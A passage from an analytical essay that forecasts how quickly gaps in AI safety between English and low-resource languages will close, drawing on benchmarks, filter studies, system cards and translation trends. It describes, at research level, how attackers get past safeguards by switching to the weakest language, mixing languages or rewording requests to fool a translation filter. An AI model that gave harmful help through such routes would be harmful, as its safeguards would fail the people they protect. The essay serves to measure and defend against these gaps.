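Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, traced how such neurons connect from one layer to the next and called these routes safety pathways. They identified pathways in ten languages and three models, then trained only the parameters on those pathways, less than 1% of the total, with English as the reference. These are the unsafe-response rates of Gemma 2 9B on MultiJail. The gap is the average rate for the four other languages minus the rate for English.

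| Training | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.5% | 9.5% | 14.6% | 20.3% | 14.6% | 12.2 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.9% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 23.2% | 12.4% | 10.4 points |
| Shared neurons only | 1.6% | 1.3% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 5.4% | 2.1 points |
| Shared pathways only | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 1.3 points |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the gap and left Bengali slightly worse, while training the shared neurons removed most of it. A gap of that size can therefore mostly close without any increase in scale. But the shared-neuron method used training data in every language it was meant to protect, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues made by translating 802 harmful requests and their refusals. The gains also come from languages that an 8- or 9-billion-parameter model already reads tolerably well.

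### Safety training in 44 languages

Both teams report that their models kept their general ability after the training, but such models can still refuse too many harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* measured both general ability and refusals of harmless requests, in many more languages. Well-behaved models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers replaced the dangerous phrases with neutral labels, such as one for an illegal substance, had a model translate the resulting template, and then replaced the labels with dangerous phrases in the target language. They also filled the same templates with innocent phrases to create matching harmless requests. From 2,000 English requests, they produced training data in 44 languages.

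They fine-tuned four small chat models on the data and then applied direct preference optimisation. The first two columns of results are averages over a test in 60 languages, and the last is the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics:

| Model | Unsafe-response rate | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
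| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

All four models became safer, but Olmo also refused seven times as many harmless requests. That figure may be too high, since human raters agreed that requests labeled harmless were harmless only 65% of the time. All four models also scored 7 to 16 points lower in mathematics. The researchers suspect that the general instruction data they mixed in caused the drop. If so, better data could avoid much of it.

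Languages missing from the training data improved almost as much as those included, which is the most useful result for a forecast. When Shen and colleagues trained on a single high-resource language, the benefit reached other high-resource languages but not low-resource ones. However, they used an older model and only one training language at a time. Training on 44 languages may make a model learn the general rule, because a rule about English words no longer fits the examples. If so, developers would need to do safety training in a few dozen languages rather than thousands.

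### Does transfer improve with size?

*How I Aligned Your Model* also tested existing models before any extra training, including two sizes of Apertus, an open Swiss model. On a set of 500 requests, the 8-billion-parameter version gave unsafe responses 4.3% of the time in English and 10.5% when the requests were translated. The 70-billion-parameter version was slightly safer in English, at 3.2%, but less safe in translation, at 14.2%. The gap therefore grew from about 6 points to 11, and on the other test set it grew from 1.6 points to 4.5. The larger model also refused fewer harmless requests, so it may be more willing to help in general.

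Results from Africa point the other way. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, had xAI's model Grok 3 generate safe and unsafe requests in English about local situations. They translated the requests into ten African languages by machine and had native speakers check them. An AI judge then scored how well each model handled the risk in a request, from 0 to 100:

| Model | English | African languages | Difference |
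|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.1 |

The difference nearly halved between the two Gemma models and almost disappeared for GPT-5.6 Luna. The scores also cover harmless requests, so they aren't rates of unsafe responses. Azime and colleagues found that weak models often avoided doing harm only because their answers were incomplete or incoherent. A larger model can therefore gain points just by writing better Hausa. Still, GPT-5.6 Luna's results show that near-equal treatment of ten African languages is possible in 2026, though the comparison can't separate the effect of scale from that of any safety training OpenAI did in those languages.

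### Filters trained on a few languages

A commercial chatbot usually has a filter as well as a model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when a product is less safe outside English, it is unclear whether the model, the filter or both have failed, and recommends testing them separately.

Filters trained only on English often carry over poorly to other languages, even though their job is simpler than a chatbot's: they label text as safe or unsafe and don't have to write anything. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open filter. In early tests, a version trained only on English missed far more harmful requests when they were translated. Adding translations of only the harmful examples taught the filter to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Including both safe and unsafe examples in every language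 fixed this.

On the AfriGuard requests, nearly half of the specialised filters scored 53.1 or less on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Half of the requests are safe, so guessing would score about 50. In the one direct comparison of sizes, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma did better than the 27-billion version. Azime and colleagues trained a filter with 270 million parameters on data from African countries, and it was competitive with models up to 30 times larger.

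In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to cover many languages with a filter trained on only a few. They started with XLM-R, a model already trained on text in 100 languages, and grouped the languages into eight clusters by how similarly XLM-R represents them. They then translated 30,000 labelled examples into one or two well-served languages per cluster, 13 in total, and trained the filter on those.

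The larger version of CREST, with about 560 million parameters, averaged 86.3 on F1 in English. In 11 low-resource languages that it had not trained on, including Hausa, Javanese and Pashto, the average was 84.8. In the version half that size, the difference from English was 2.2 points instead of 1.6. For two languages, Bansal and Mishra also compared transfer with direct training:

| Test language | Filter trained on that language | Filter trained on Hindi |
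|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 84.7 | 83.9 |
| Sindhi | 85.6 | 86.1 |

Hindi examples were about as useful as examples in the target language. Similarity between the languages mattered. On languages in the Indian cluster, a filter trained on Hindi scored 86.3, compared with 82.7 for one trained on Chinese.

These results are the best evidence for transfer in filters, but they probably overstate how well CREST works. All the tests outside English are machine translations, which tend to keep the plain wording of the original. Some of the test sets contain only harmful requests, so a filter that flags too much loses no points on them. JBB-Behaviors has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and a filter that flagged everything would score 66.7 on it. The larger CREST scored 78.1 there in English but 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai. The 100 languages CREST is said to cover are also the ones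 XLM-R learned in general training, so languages outside that list don't benefit from that training.

### Translating a request before checking it

A developer can avoid the need for transfer by translating each request into English and running an English filter on the translation. Of the safeguards described here, this one depends most directly on translation quality.

Let *d* be the share of harmful English requests that the filter catches, and *q* the share of harmful requests whose translation keeps whatever made them harmful. Let *f* be the share of the spoiled translations that the filter flags anyway. The filter then catches

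*q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

of the harmful requests in the other language. Its shortfall compared with English is

(1 − *q*) × (*d* − *f*)

Suppose the filter catches 95% of harmful requests in English and flags 10% of translations that have lost the harmful meaning. If 80% of translations from Swahili keep that meaning, the filter catches 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78%, a shortfall of 17 points from English. If a better translation system raises that 80% to 90%, the filter catches 86.5% and the shortfall drops to 8.5 points. Halving the share of translations that lose the harmful meaning halves the shortfall, so the share and the shortfall have the same half-life. Perfect translation would raise the catch rate only to 95%, the rate in English.

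Average translation scores are only a rough guide to *q*. A fluent translation can lose the one word that makes a request harmful. MultiJail's translation into Bengali, for example, changed hot-wiring a car to warming it up. If a translator from Bengali made the same mistake, the filter would receive a harmless question. A clumsy translation can also score poorly and still preserve a request for a poison.

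Bansal and Mishra's results suggest that translating text into English first can already improve filtering. On IndicSafe, a set of texts originally written in Indian languages, CREST scored 81.8 on the originals and 84.9 on English translations. Translation also made it possible to use PolyGuard, a larger filter that doesn't support most of those languages. PolyGuard scored 91.4 on the translations, almost 10 points higher than CREST on the originals.

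Lucas and colleagues object that translation adds delay and cost, strips out the cultural context that makes some statements harmful, and gives attackers a new target. The AfriGuard results support the point about context. When Azime and colleagues asked models to sort requests into ten kinds of harm, the best scored below 60 on F1, and one of the strongest scored only 58 on the English versions. Those versions contain no translation errors, so a better translator would not have helped.

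The attacker's advantage is probably the more serious problem. Ordinary users' requests are mistranslated at the average rate, but an attacker can reword a request until the translator gets it wrong and the model still interprets it correctly. This is easiest when a cheap translator is used to screen requests to a much stronger model. Using the strong model as the translator would help, because it would tend to make the same errors in both roles, but each check would cost more.

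Anyone who runs a copy of a model with public weights can leave out the filters, so the model's safety in Hausa depends entirely on what it has learned to refuse.

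## How far can the translation record be applied to safety?

The gap in translation quality between high-resource and low-resource languages has halved in about four years for the average model and in as little as 1.3 years for OpenAI's best. Those rates are a guide to safety only if the same causes drive both gaps. Some causes are shared, but translation and safety also differ in ways that mostly suggest the safety gap will close more slowly.

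### What the two gaps have in common

The translation gap and the safety gap both depend on how much training text a language has. M-GATE's translation scores closely follow a language's share of the web, and ChatGPT's unsafe-response rate on MultiJail rose at each step from high-resource to low-resource languages. According to several studies reviewed by Lemofouet and colleagues, safety training fails to carry over to some languages mainly because general training includes little text in them. Training on related languages also helps with both gaps. The CREST filter handled Assamese almost as well when trained on Hindi examples as when trained on Assamese ones, much as German and Dutch help a model translate Yiddish.

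Developers' choices also affect translation quality. Burkert and colleagues note that some laboratories leave a low-resource language out of their training data, while others deliberately invest in it. The measured half-lives therefore already reflect uneven effort, and effort on safety is likely to be uneven too.

Translation tends to improve on all subjects at once, and refusal may do the same. Zhang and colleagues used factor analysis, which estimates how many separate traits are needed to explain a pattern of answers. On MultiJail, the main factor was 7.4 times as large as the next one, so a model that refuses requests about drugs tends to refuse requests about weapons as well. On XSafety, the ratio was only 3.3, just above the minimum of 3 they set for treating safety as a single trait. If refusal carries over to Hausa, it will probably do so for many kinds of harm together.

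### An attacker can choose the weakest language

Users and developers usually judge a translation system by its average quality or its quality in the languages they need. But someone seeking harmful help can try every language and use the one with the weakest safeguards.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of harmful requests in 18 languages and to 20% in two others. The average across the 20 languages is (18 × 1% + 2 × 20%) / 20 = 2.9%. If the developer halves the rate in the 18 safer languages, the average falls to 2.45%, but the worst-language rate stays at 20%. Halving the rate in the other two instead would lower the average to 1.9% and the worst-language rate to 10%.

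Weighting the average by use hides the problem further. If speakers of the two weak languages send 2% of requests, the average over all requests is 1.38%, which gives the developer little statistical reason to look for a fault.

Greater capability can widen the safety gap between languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems for detecting hateful messages, ranging from a keyword list to two recent multilingual filters. They measured how well each system ranked hateful messages above similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew even though the average improved.

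A developer doesn't have to make a model safe in every language it can read. Software can identify the language of a request, so the developer can decline requests in languages it hasn't tested or translate them into English first. Declining them would immediately lower the rate of unsafe responses in the language where the model does worst, but it would also cut off speakers of the untested languages.

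Attackers can also mix languages. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reports that rewriting harmful English requests in a mixture of languages raised the unsafe-response rate from about 9% to 69%, and to over 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. A correction that redirected the model's attention to the dangerous words recovered about 80% of the lost safety. Many people in India and Africa mix languages in ordinary conversation, so a developer can't simply block mixed-language requests.

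Measuring the worst-language rate is harder than measuring an average. Suppose a model's true unsafe-response rate is 5% in all 20 languages, and a test sends it 315 requests in each language. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measured rates will average about 7%, although no language is really worse than the others. Sabadin and colleagues warn that this effect inflates the measured gap between the best and worst languages even when a system serves all of them equally.

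### Norms of harm vary by place

Each English–Swahili sentence pair gives a model a correct translation to learn from. Safety training also needs examples of correct answers, but people in different places disagree about some of them, so an example translated from English can teach an answer that is wrong where the other language is spoken.

Slurs are an example within English. Sabadin and colleagues cite an earlier test of four systems on sentences in which members of a group used a slur for themselves in a friendly or political way. The systems recognised only 18% to 40% of these sentences as harmless. More English text had not solved the problem, because the same word can be an insult or a sign of solidarity depending on who uses it.

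Other harms rarely appear in English data. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. Banerjee and colleagues report that small and medium models that looked safe on standard toxicity scores still produced answers that local annotators found harmful or insensitive. A translated test would miss such answers, so the measured safety gap could close while these harms continued.

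The best reply is that people almost everywhere agree about the gravest harms. Instructions for poisoning someone are as dangerous in Amharic as in English, and the correct response is the same. Learning local norms may not require much data either. Banerjee and colleagues describe a project that collected judgements from annotators in several cultures and trained models on them. The training substantially reduced culturally harmful answers without making the models less useful.

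The translation record is therefore a better guide to harms that people recognise everywhere than to harms that depend on local norms. The projections below cover only universally recognised harms, because existing tests mostly measure those.

### Customers notice bad translation sooner

A Swahili speaker who gets a bad translation can see that something is wrong and switch to another product. When a chatbot helps someone write a fraudulent message in Swahili, the user is satisfied, and the victim may never know that a chatbot was involved. Developers therefore get less feedback from the market about missing safeguards than about bad translations.

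The feedback they do get can mislead them. People complain when a filter blocks a harmless message, but nobody sees most of the harmful messages it misses. A filter that understands almost nothing in a language may rarely block anything in it, including harmless messages. Sabadin and colleagues found that if one counts only false alarms, the language a system handles worst can appear to be the most fairly treated.

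A public scandal could make up for the missing complaints, since one serious case can force a company to act faster than thousands of bad translations would. But the history of social media shows that a scandal in one poorly served country doesn't necessarily lead to better protection in the next. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment, commissioned by Facebook, that found the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. In 2023 Amnesty International reported that the same company had failed to properly moderate content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Both cases concern posts written by people rather than answers from a chatbot.

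A correction made after a complaint in English may also work only in English. Banerjee and colleagues report that when researchers used English to edit a fact in a model, the change often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. They warn that the same may happen with safety patches. If so, every round of English complaints and corrections would widen the gap.

### Developers can reuse English filters

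Safety has one advantage over translation: a developer can use an English safety filter with a model that works in Yoruba, whereas it can't turn a good English–French translator into a good English–Yoruba one. If the developer translates each request into English before the filter checks it, the gap between the filter's performance in Yoruba and in English shrinks as fast as the share of translations that lose the harmful meaning.

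Filters can already remove the safety gap between well-served languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) put 2,680 harmful requests to 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the developers' filters blocked every request before it reached the model, so there was no gap.

On a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal), the other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English alone. Since a quarter of the requests were in English, the gap between English and the other three languages was closer to 0.04. It was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.65 in English and about 0.49 in the other three.

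The perfect results are less informative than they look because the study did not test how many harmless requests the filters would also block. The filters stopped every request for advice on regulated matters such as medicine or law, while half of the other models complied with such requests nearly every time. Blocking them all may be good protection or excessive caution.

Evidence on less well-served languages is mixed. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which translating text into English and then classifying it worked better than a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. Banerjee and colleagues counter that filters based on translation often miss harmful content and misjudge other text because of translation errors.

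### Projections to 2030

A safety gap that shrinks at a constant proportional rate takes about 3.3 half-lives (log₂ 10) to fall from 10 points to 1. At the four-year half-life of the average translation model, that would take about 13 years, until early 2040. It would take a little over four years at OpenAI's 1.3-year half-life, and almost 27 at the eight-year half-life estimated for scaling without targeted work.

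The starting gap depends on the language. These are rough estimates for leading commercial models, as customers use them, on plainly worded harmful requests:

- **Well-served languages, such as Spanish and Japanese: 2 points.** GPT-4's gap in high-resource languages was 2.6 points in 2023. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which reports on the Singapore-led exercise, found that safeguards outside English tended to lag only slightly, with the weakest protection against jailbreaks.
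- **Middling languages, such as Thai and Bengali: 4 points.** Zhang and colleagues found overall unsafe-response rates of 2.3% to 4.4% for Claude models and 4.2% to 6.6% for GPT models across ten languages, which leaves little room for large gaps. Some Gemini and Grok models had much higher rates.
- **Poorly served languages, such as Yoruba and Tigrinya: 12 points.** This is close to a guess. In Yoruba, the gap was 23 points for GPT-4o Mini but −7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and nobody has published a comparable figure for Tigrinya.

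The table projects these gaps four years ahead, to the end of 2030:

| Languages | Gap now | Faster case (half-life 1.3 years) | Average translation rate (4 years) | Slower case (8 years) | Growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-served | 2 points | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Middling | 4 points | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Poorly served | 12 points | 1.4 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 30 |

In the faster case, safety improves as quickly as OpenAI's translation did, and developers extend their filters to nearly every language their models can read. In the slower case, developers rely on scaling and do little safety work outside English. Oppong and colleagues found that little of the English harmful direction reappears in four African languages. This makes the slower case more plausible for poorly served languages, although they tested only small models.

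The gaps grow for different reasons. In well-served languages, models already understand nearly everything, so the gap grows only if English improves faster, as it did between generations of Qwen models. For example, if the English rate falls from 4% to 1% and the Spanish rate from 6% to 4%, the gap grows from 2 points to 3. The 6-point figure for middling languages assumes that English improves somewhat faster and that comprehension rises slightly.

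If the safety gap widens in poorly served languages, the main cause would be a large rise in comprehension. Suppose a model understands 28% of harmful requests in Tigrinya and helps with half of those. Its unsafe-response rate is 14%, or 12 points above an English rate of 2%. If it later understands 80% and helps with 40% of those, its unsafe-response rate rises to 32%, and the gap grows to 30 points if the English rate stays the same. The model then helps with more than twice as many harmful requests, even though it is more likely to refuse the ones it understands.

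### The record of past AI forecasts

Thirteen years is a long time in AI, and forecasters have usually underestimated progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

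Todd's forecasts were among the more ambitious, but several still underestimated progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The score had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

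The errors went in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project's review of an unusually fast scenario, reports a survey forecast of 88% on one benchmark by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%.

 

Nearly all of these forecasts concern capability, and safety may progress differently. In a forecasting contest that began in August 2021, participants expected AI to score 12.7% on a mathematics test by the following June, but it scored 50.3%. They also expected image classifiers to withstand deliberate tampering in 70.4% of cases, but the actual figure was 66.6%. This measure was the closest to safety of the contest's four, and the only one on which progress was slower than expected.

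Todd partly attributes his early errors to his choice of trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster new one. The four-year half-life is less prone to that mistake because M-GATE's models date from May 2024 to June 2026 and already reflect the faster pace, though progress could accelerate further.

The forecast can reasonably be adjusted by assuming faster progress only on the part of the problem that depends on capability. Suppose that half of the progress on safety gaps comes from better comprehension and transfer, and half from developers' work on refusals and filters. If the first half is twice as fast as the translation record implies and the second half matches it, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. The half-life falls from 4 years to about 2.7, and a gap of 10 points takes about 9 years to shrink to 1 point instead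 of 13.

Even that adjustment doesn't suit every language. If a model still understands few requests in a language, faster progress in comprehension could make the safety gap widen sooner.

### Probabilities and dated questions

The following probabilities are the author's judgement, not the output of a model. They take the shorter half-life into account and refer to the average gap in each group at the end of 2030, for the same leading commercial models and plainly worded requests:

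| Languages | 1 point or less | Narrower than now, but above 1 point | As wide as now or wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-served | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Middling | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Poorly served | 10% | 55% | 35% |

In well-served languages, the safety gap has to halve only once to reach 1 point, and filters have already cut it by more than half in some products. In poorly served languages, it has to halve more than three and a half times in four years, slightly faster than OpenAI's pace in translation. The 35% chance of no improvement in poorly served languages reflects both rising comprehension and weak commercial pressure to add safeguards.

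Because the starting gaps are uncertain, more specific questions make a better test of this forecast:

| Question | Date | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does any model average at least 0.80 in M-GATE's ten low-resource languages, on the current 50 hardest sentences? | End of 2027 | 75% |
| Do the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have an average gap of 2 points or less in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese on MultiJail? | End of 2028 | 50% |
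| Does the highest-scoring downloadable model, run without a filter, have a gap of more than 5 points in Yoruba? | End of 2028 | 65% |
| In a test of at least 50 languages, is the worst-language rate of any leading commercial product within 5 points of its English rate? | End of 2030 | 25% |

M-GATE's public leaderboard should settle the translation question, since Burkert and colleagues keep old scores and label any change to the set of sentences. Each safety question depends on someone running the tests, and lapses if nobody has published a suitable result by its date. MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained models on its requests. A small gap on it would be more convincing if a new set of requests gave the same result.

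## Which measurements would show early that the gaps are closing?

The safety questions in the forecast may not be resolved until the end of 2028 or later. Leading indicators, which change before the safety gap does, could justify revising the forecast sooner. To make a model safer in Yoruba, a developer usually first needs test requests in Yoruba, a reliable way to grade the answers, and examples of good and bad answers. Outsiders can look for signs of each.

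### Which languages developers test

Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for harmful requests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It also reports an average of 94.0% on Global MMLU, a test of knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. A second knowledge test covers ten Indian languages, of which only Hindi is in the safety test.

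Anthropic combines its results for the seven safety languages into one figure. Fable 5.1's unsafe-response rate was 5.33% through the API, the interface other companies build products on. The rate was 0.47% on claude.ai, where a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) includes safety advice. Anthropic ran both tests without the filters it uses in its products.

A pooled rate doesn't reveal the gap between languages, but it does limit how large the gap can be. If a test has the same number of requests in each of *k* languages and the pooled rate is *a*, the rate in any one language can't exceed *k* × *a*. It would reach that limit only if every unsafe answer were in that language. With seven languages, the limits are:

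| Test of Fable 5.1 | Pooled unsafe-response rate | Highest possible rate in one language |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects, API | 5.33% | 37.3% |
| All subjects, claude.ai | 0.47% | 3.3% |
| Child safety, API | 0.10% | 0.7% |

Assuming the seven languages had equal shares of the requests, no gap on claude.ai was wider than about 3 points, and on child safety there was almost no gap even through the API. This fits the forecast's assumption that leading products have small gaps in well-served languages. A company that builds a Hindi product on the API without its own safety instructions can't tell from the published figure whether its product would have no gap or a very large one.

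The same card compares Fable 5.1 with an earlier model, Opus 5. Fable 5.1 scored higher on the 42-language knowledge test (94.0% against 92.5%) but gave more unsafe answers through the API (5.3% against 3.7%). Most of the increase came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request and then gave practical details as harm-reduction advice. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, but better knowledge of many languages still did not come with safer answers in the seven that Anthropic tested.

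Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports a slightly lower harmless rate than Opus 5's and again attributes the difference to certain subjects, mainly illegal substances. Because Anthropic retests older models whenever it updates its requests, each card has comparable results for several models. If Anthropic split those results by language, outsiders could start to calculate a half-life for the safety gap, which no published test yet allows.

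OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, groups its main safety results by type of harm. Its tests against fixed jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. The main test uses difficult conversations modelled on real use, so it may include many languages, but results grouped by harm can't show how the model does in any one language. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, groups its safety tests under the same headings.

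One of OpenAI's methods would work well for languages. In its test of longer jailbreaks, an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A developer could make each attempt in a different language. If the unsafe-response rates in *n* languages are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is

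1 − (1 − *u*₁) × (1 − *u*₂) × … × (1 − *u*ₙ)

In the earlier example, with rates of 1% in 18 languages and 20% in two, an attacker who tries all 20 succeeds 47% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a model that refuses a request in one language is more likely to refuse it in another. Reporting this number would still give developers a reason to fix the two weak languages.

### What the industry has promised

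In February 2026 developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the signatories recognised the need to strengthen multilingual capabilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures. Outsiders can't check whether a company has recognised a need, so a more useful measure is which languages appear in its published tests. Seven months later, Anthropic's published results on harmful requests included one Indian language and no African ones.

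The Forum's own brief, from July 2026, says that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. It advises developers to report results by language, type of harm and disagreement between graders, not as one aggregate score. Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to the Forum, but the advice concerns tests for weapons and cyberattacks, so a pooled figure for general harmful requests doesn't strictly go against it.

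The Forum also suggests sorting languages into tiers. Developers would test high-priority languages fully, test a further group for basic capability, and set a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. The Forum recommends testing more languages for jailbreaks, since an attacker can use a language that few customers do. Publishing the minimum standard, with a number and a list of languages, would be a stronger signal than another general commitment.

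Safety tests about weapons will probably be the last to become available in these languages. A reviewer grading an answer about a pathogen in Hausa needs to know both biology and Hausa, and few people do. The test questions can contain dangerous details, so a developer can't send them to just any translator, and export controls may restrict who can read them. A developer could therefore close its gap on fraud or drugs while knowing very little about its gap on biological weapons.

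Academic safety research also concentrates on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong et al., 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that the imbalance between English and other languages was growing, and that even high-resource languages other than English received little attention.

The forecast should change if a leading developer publishes separate unsafe-response rates for at least 20 languages, including five that are poorly served. Even bad results would replace the guessed 12-point starting gap with a measured one and show that the developer has the test requests and graders it needs to work on the problem. Publication is an imperfect sign because a company may test a language privately for a year before it reports anything.

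### Reward-model accuracy

The most useful technical indicator is reward-model accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model picks the answer that native speakers prefer. Safety training can't narrow a gap if it relies on a reward model that does no better than chance, so accuracy has to rise before the gap can close.

The amount by which accuracy exceeds 50% matters more than one might expect. Let *p* be the accuracy and *m* = 2*p* − 1 the surplus of right choices over wrong ones. If the mistakes are independent, the number of comparisons needed to tell better behaviour from worse, at a given level of confidence, is proportional to

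(1 − *m*²) / *m*²

Suppose that a reward model is right 90% of the time in English. These are the numbers of comparisons it would need in another language to give an equally reliable signal:

| Accuracy in the other language | Surplus *m* | Comparisons needed, relative to English |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 3 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 43 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 176 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

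A developer could collect three times as many comparisons, but probably not 43 times as many in a language where they are hard to find. The calculation overstates the benefit of more data, because real mistakes are often systematic. If a reward model always scores longer Hausa answers higher, further comparisons only reinforce the error.

For languages such as Hausa and Kamba, the only accuracy figure in the research described so far is the 49.4% that Shen and colleagues measured on a small model in 2024. Large models understand these languages much better now, so accuracy may already have risen without anyone publishing the result. The forecast should become more optimistic if a current reward model reaches 80% in at least five poorly served languages while scoring about 90% in English on the same pairs. A low score would be weaker evidence for pessimism, because English safety training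 or filters can also close a gap.

### Agreement between automated and native-speaker graders

Developers use automated graders to check each new version of a model, so a fault that the graders miss in Telugu is likely to reach the product. Grading in a language should therefore improve before the model's behaviour does. The quality of grading also determines whether anyone can believe a report that a gap has closed.

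Let *u* be the true unsafe-response rate, *s* the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as unsafe. The measured rate is

*u* × *s* + (1 − *u*) × *f*

Suppose that the true rates of unsafe answers are 4% in English and 10% in Telugu, and that the grader wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as unsafe in both languages. If it catches 95% of unsafe answers in English but only 60% in Telugu, the measured rates are 4.8% and 6.9%, so the measured gap is about 2 points when the true gap is 6.

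In the Singapore-led exercise, people overruled the automated grader on 15% of Telugu answers, but the agreement rate is a poor measure of progress. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a grader that marks every answer safe will still match a perfect human grader 95% of the time. *s* is the number to watch, and the forecast should change if it comes within 5 points of its English value in ten languages, half of them poorly served.

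Measuring *s* takes a lot of human work. With 200 answers that native speakers have judged unsafe, a catch rate of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If one answer in ten is unsafe, people would have to read 2,000 answers per language to find those 200. A developer that validates an automated grader in Japanese learns little about how it performs in Igbo, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends validating graders separately for each language before relying on them.

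### Preference data from native speakers

The indicator is the number of pairs of preferred and rejected answers that native speakers have written or judged in their own language. Developers must collect this data before training on it, so the number could give outsiders several months' notice.

The number of requests is probably not the main obstacle, since the experiments with shared neurons and with 44 languages started from only 802 and 2,000. But translated requests can miss harms that have no English equivalent. The Forum describes an exercise in which Singapore's media and technology regulator had more than 350 people from nine Asian countries test models for bias in regional languages. They got the models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes, so native speakers can collect enough local examples to be useful if someone organises the work.

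Developers reveal little about the data they have collected. Anthropic writes in its Fable 5.1 card that crowd workers help through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but it doesn't name the languages they work in. The Forum says that any safety training outside English is limited to a handful of high-resource languages. If a developer released 2,000 native-speaker pairs in each of 20 poorly served languages, or described such a collection in a system card, that would justify a more optimistic forecast. This measure ranks below grader agreement because a developer can have the data and give it almost no weight in training.

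### Tokens per sentence

Software often splits text in poorly served languages into many more tokens than the same text in English. The indicator is the number of tokens in a sentence divided by the number in its English translation. If an English sentence takes 20 tokens and the Amharic version takes 80, the ratio is 4, and the same amount of training computation covers only a quarter as much Amharic as English.

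Developers choose the vocabulary before general training begins, so this ratio changes earlier than anything else described here. It is also easy to check, because commercial services report token counts for billing. The ratio is still often high for poorly served languages, including Amharic.

The ratio ranks last because it mainly affects comprehension. If it fell below 2 in ten poorly served languages, models would probably translate those languages better within a generation or two. Without progress on refusals, the safety gap might then widen. A lower ratio should therefore shorten the forecast for translation, but it is a good sign for safety only if reward models or graders also improve.

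### How far each result would move the forecast

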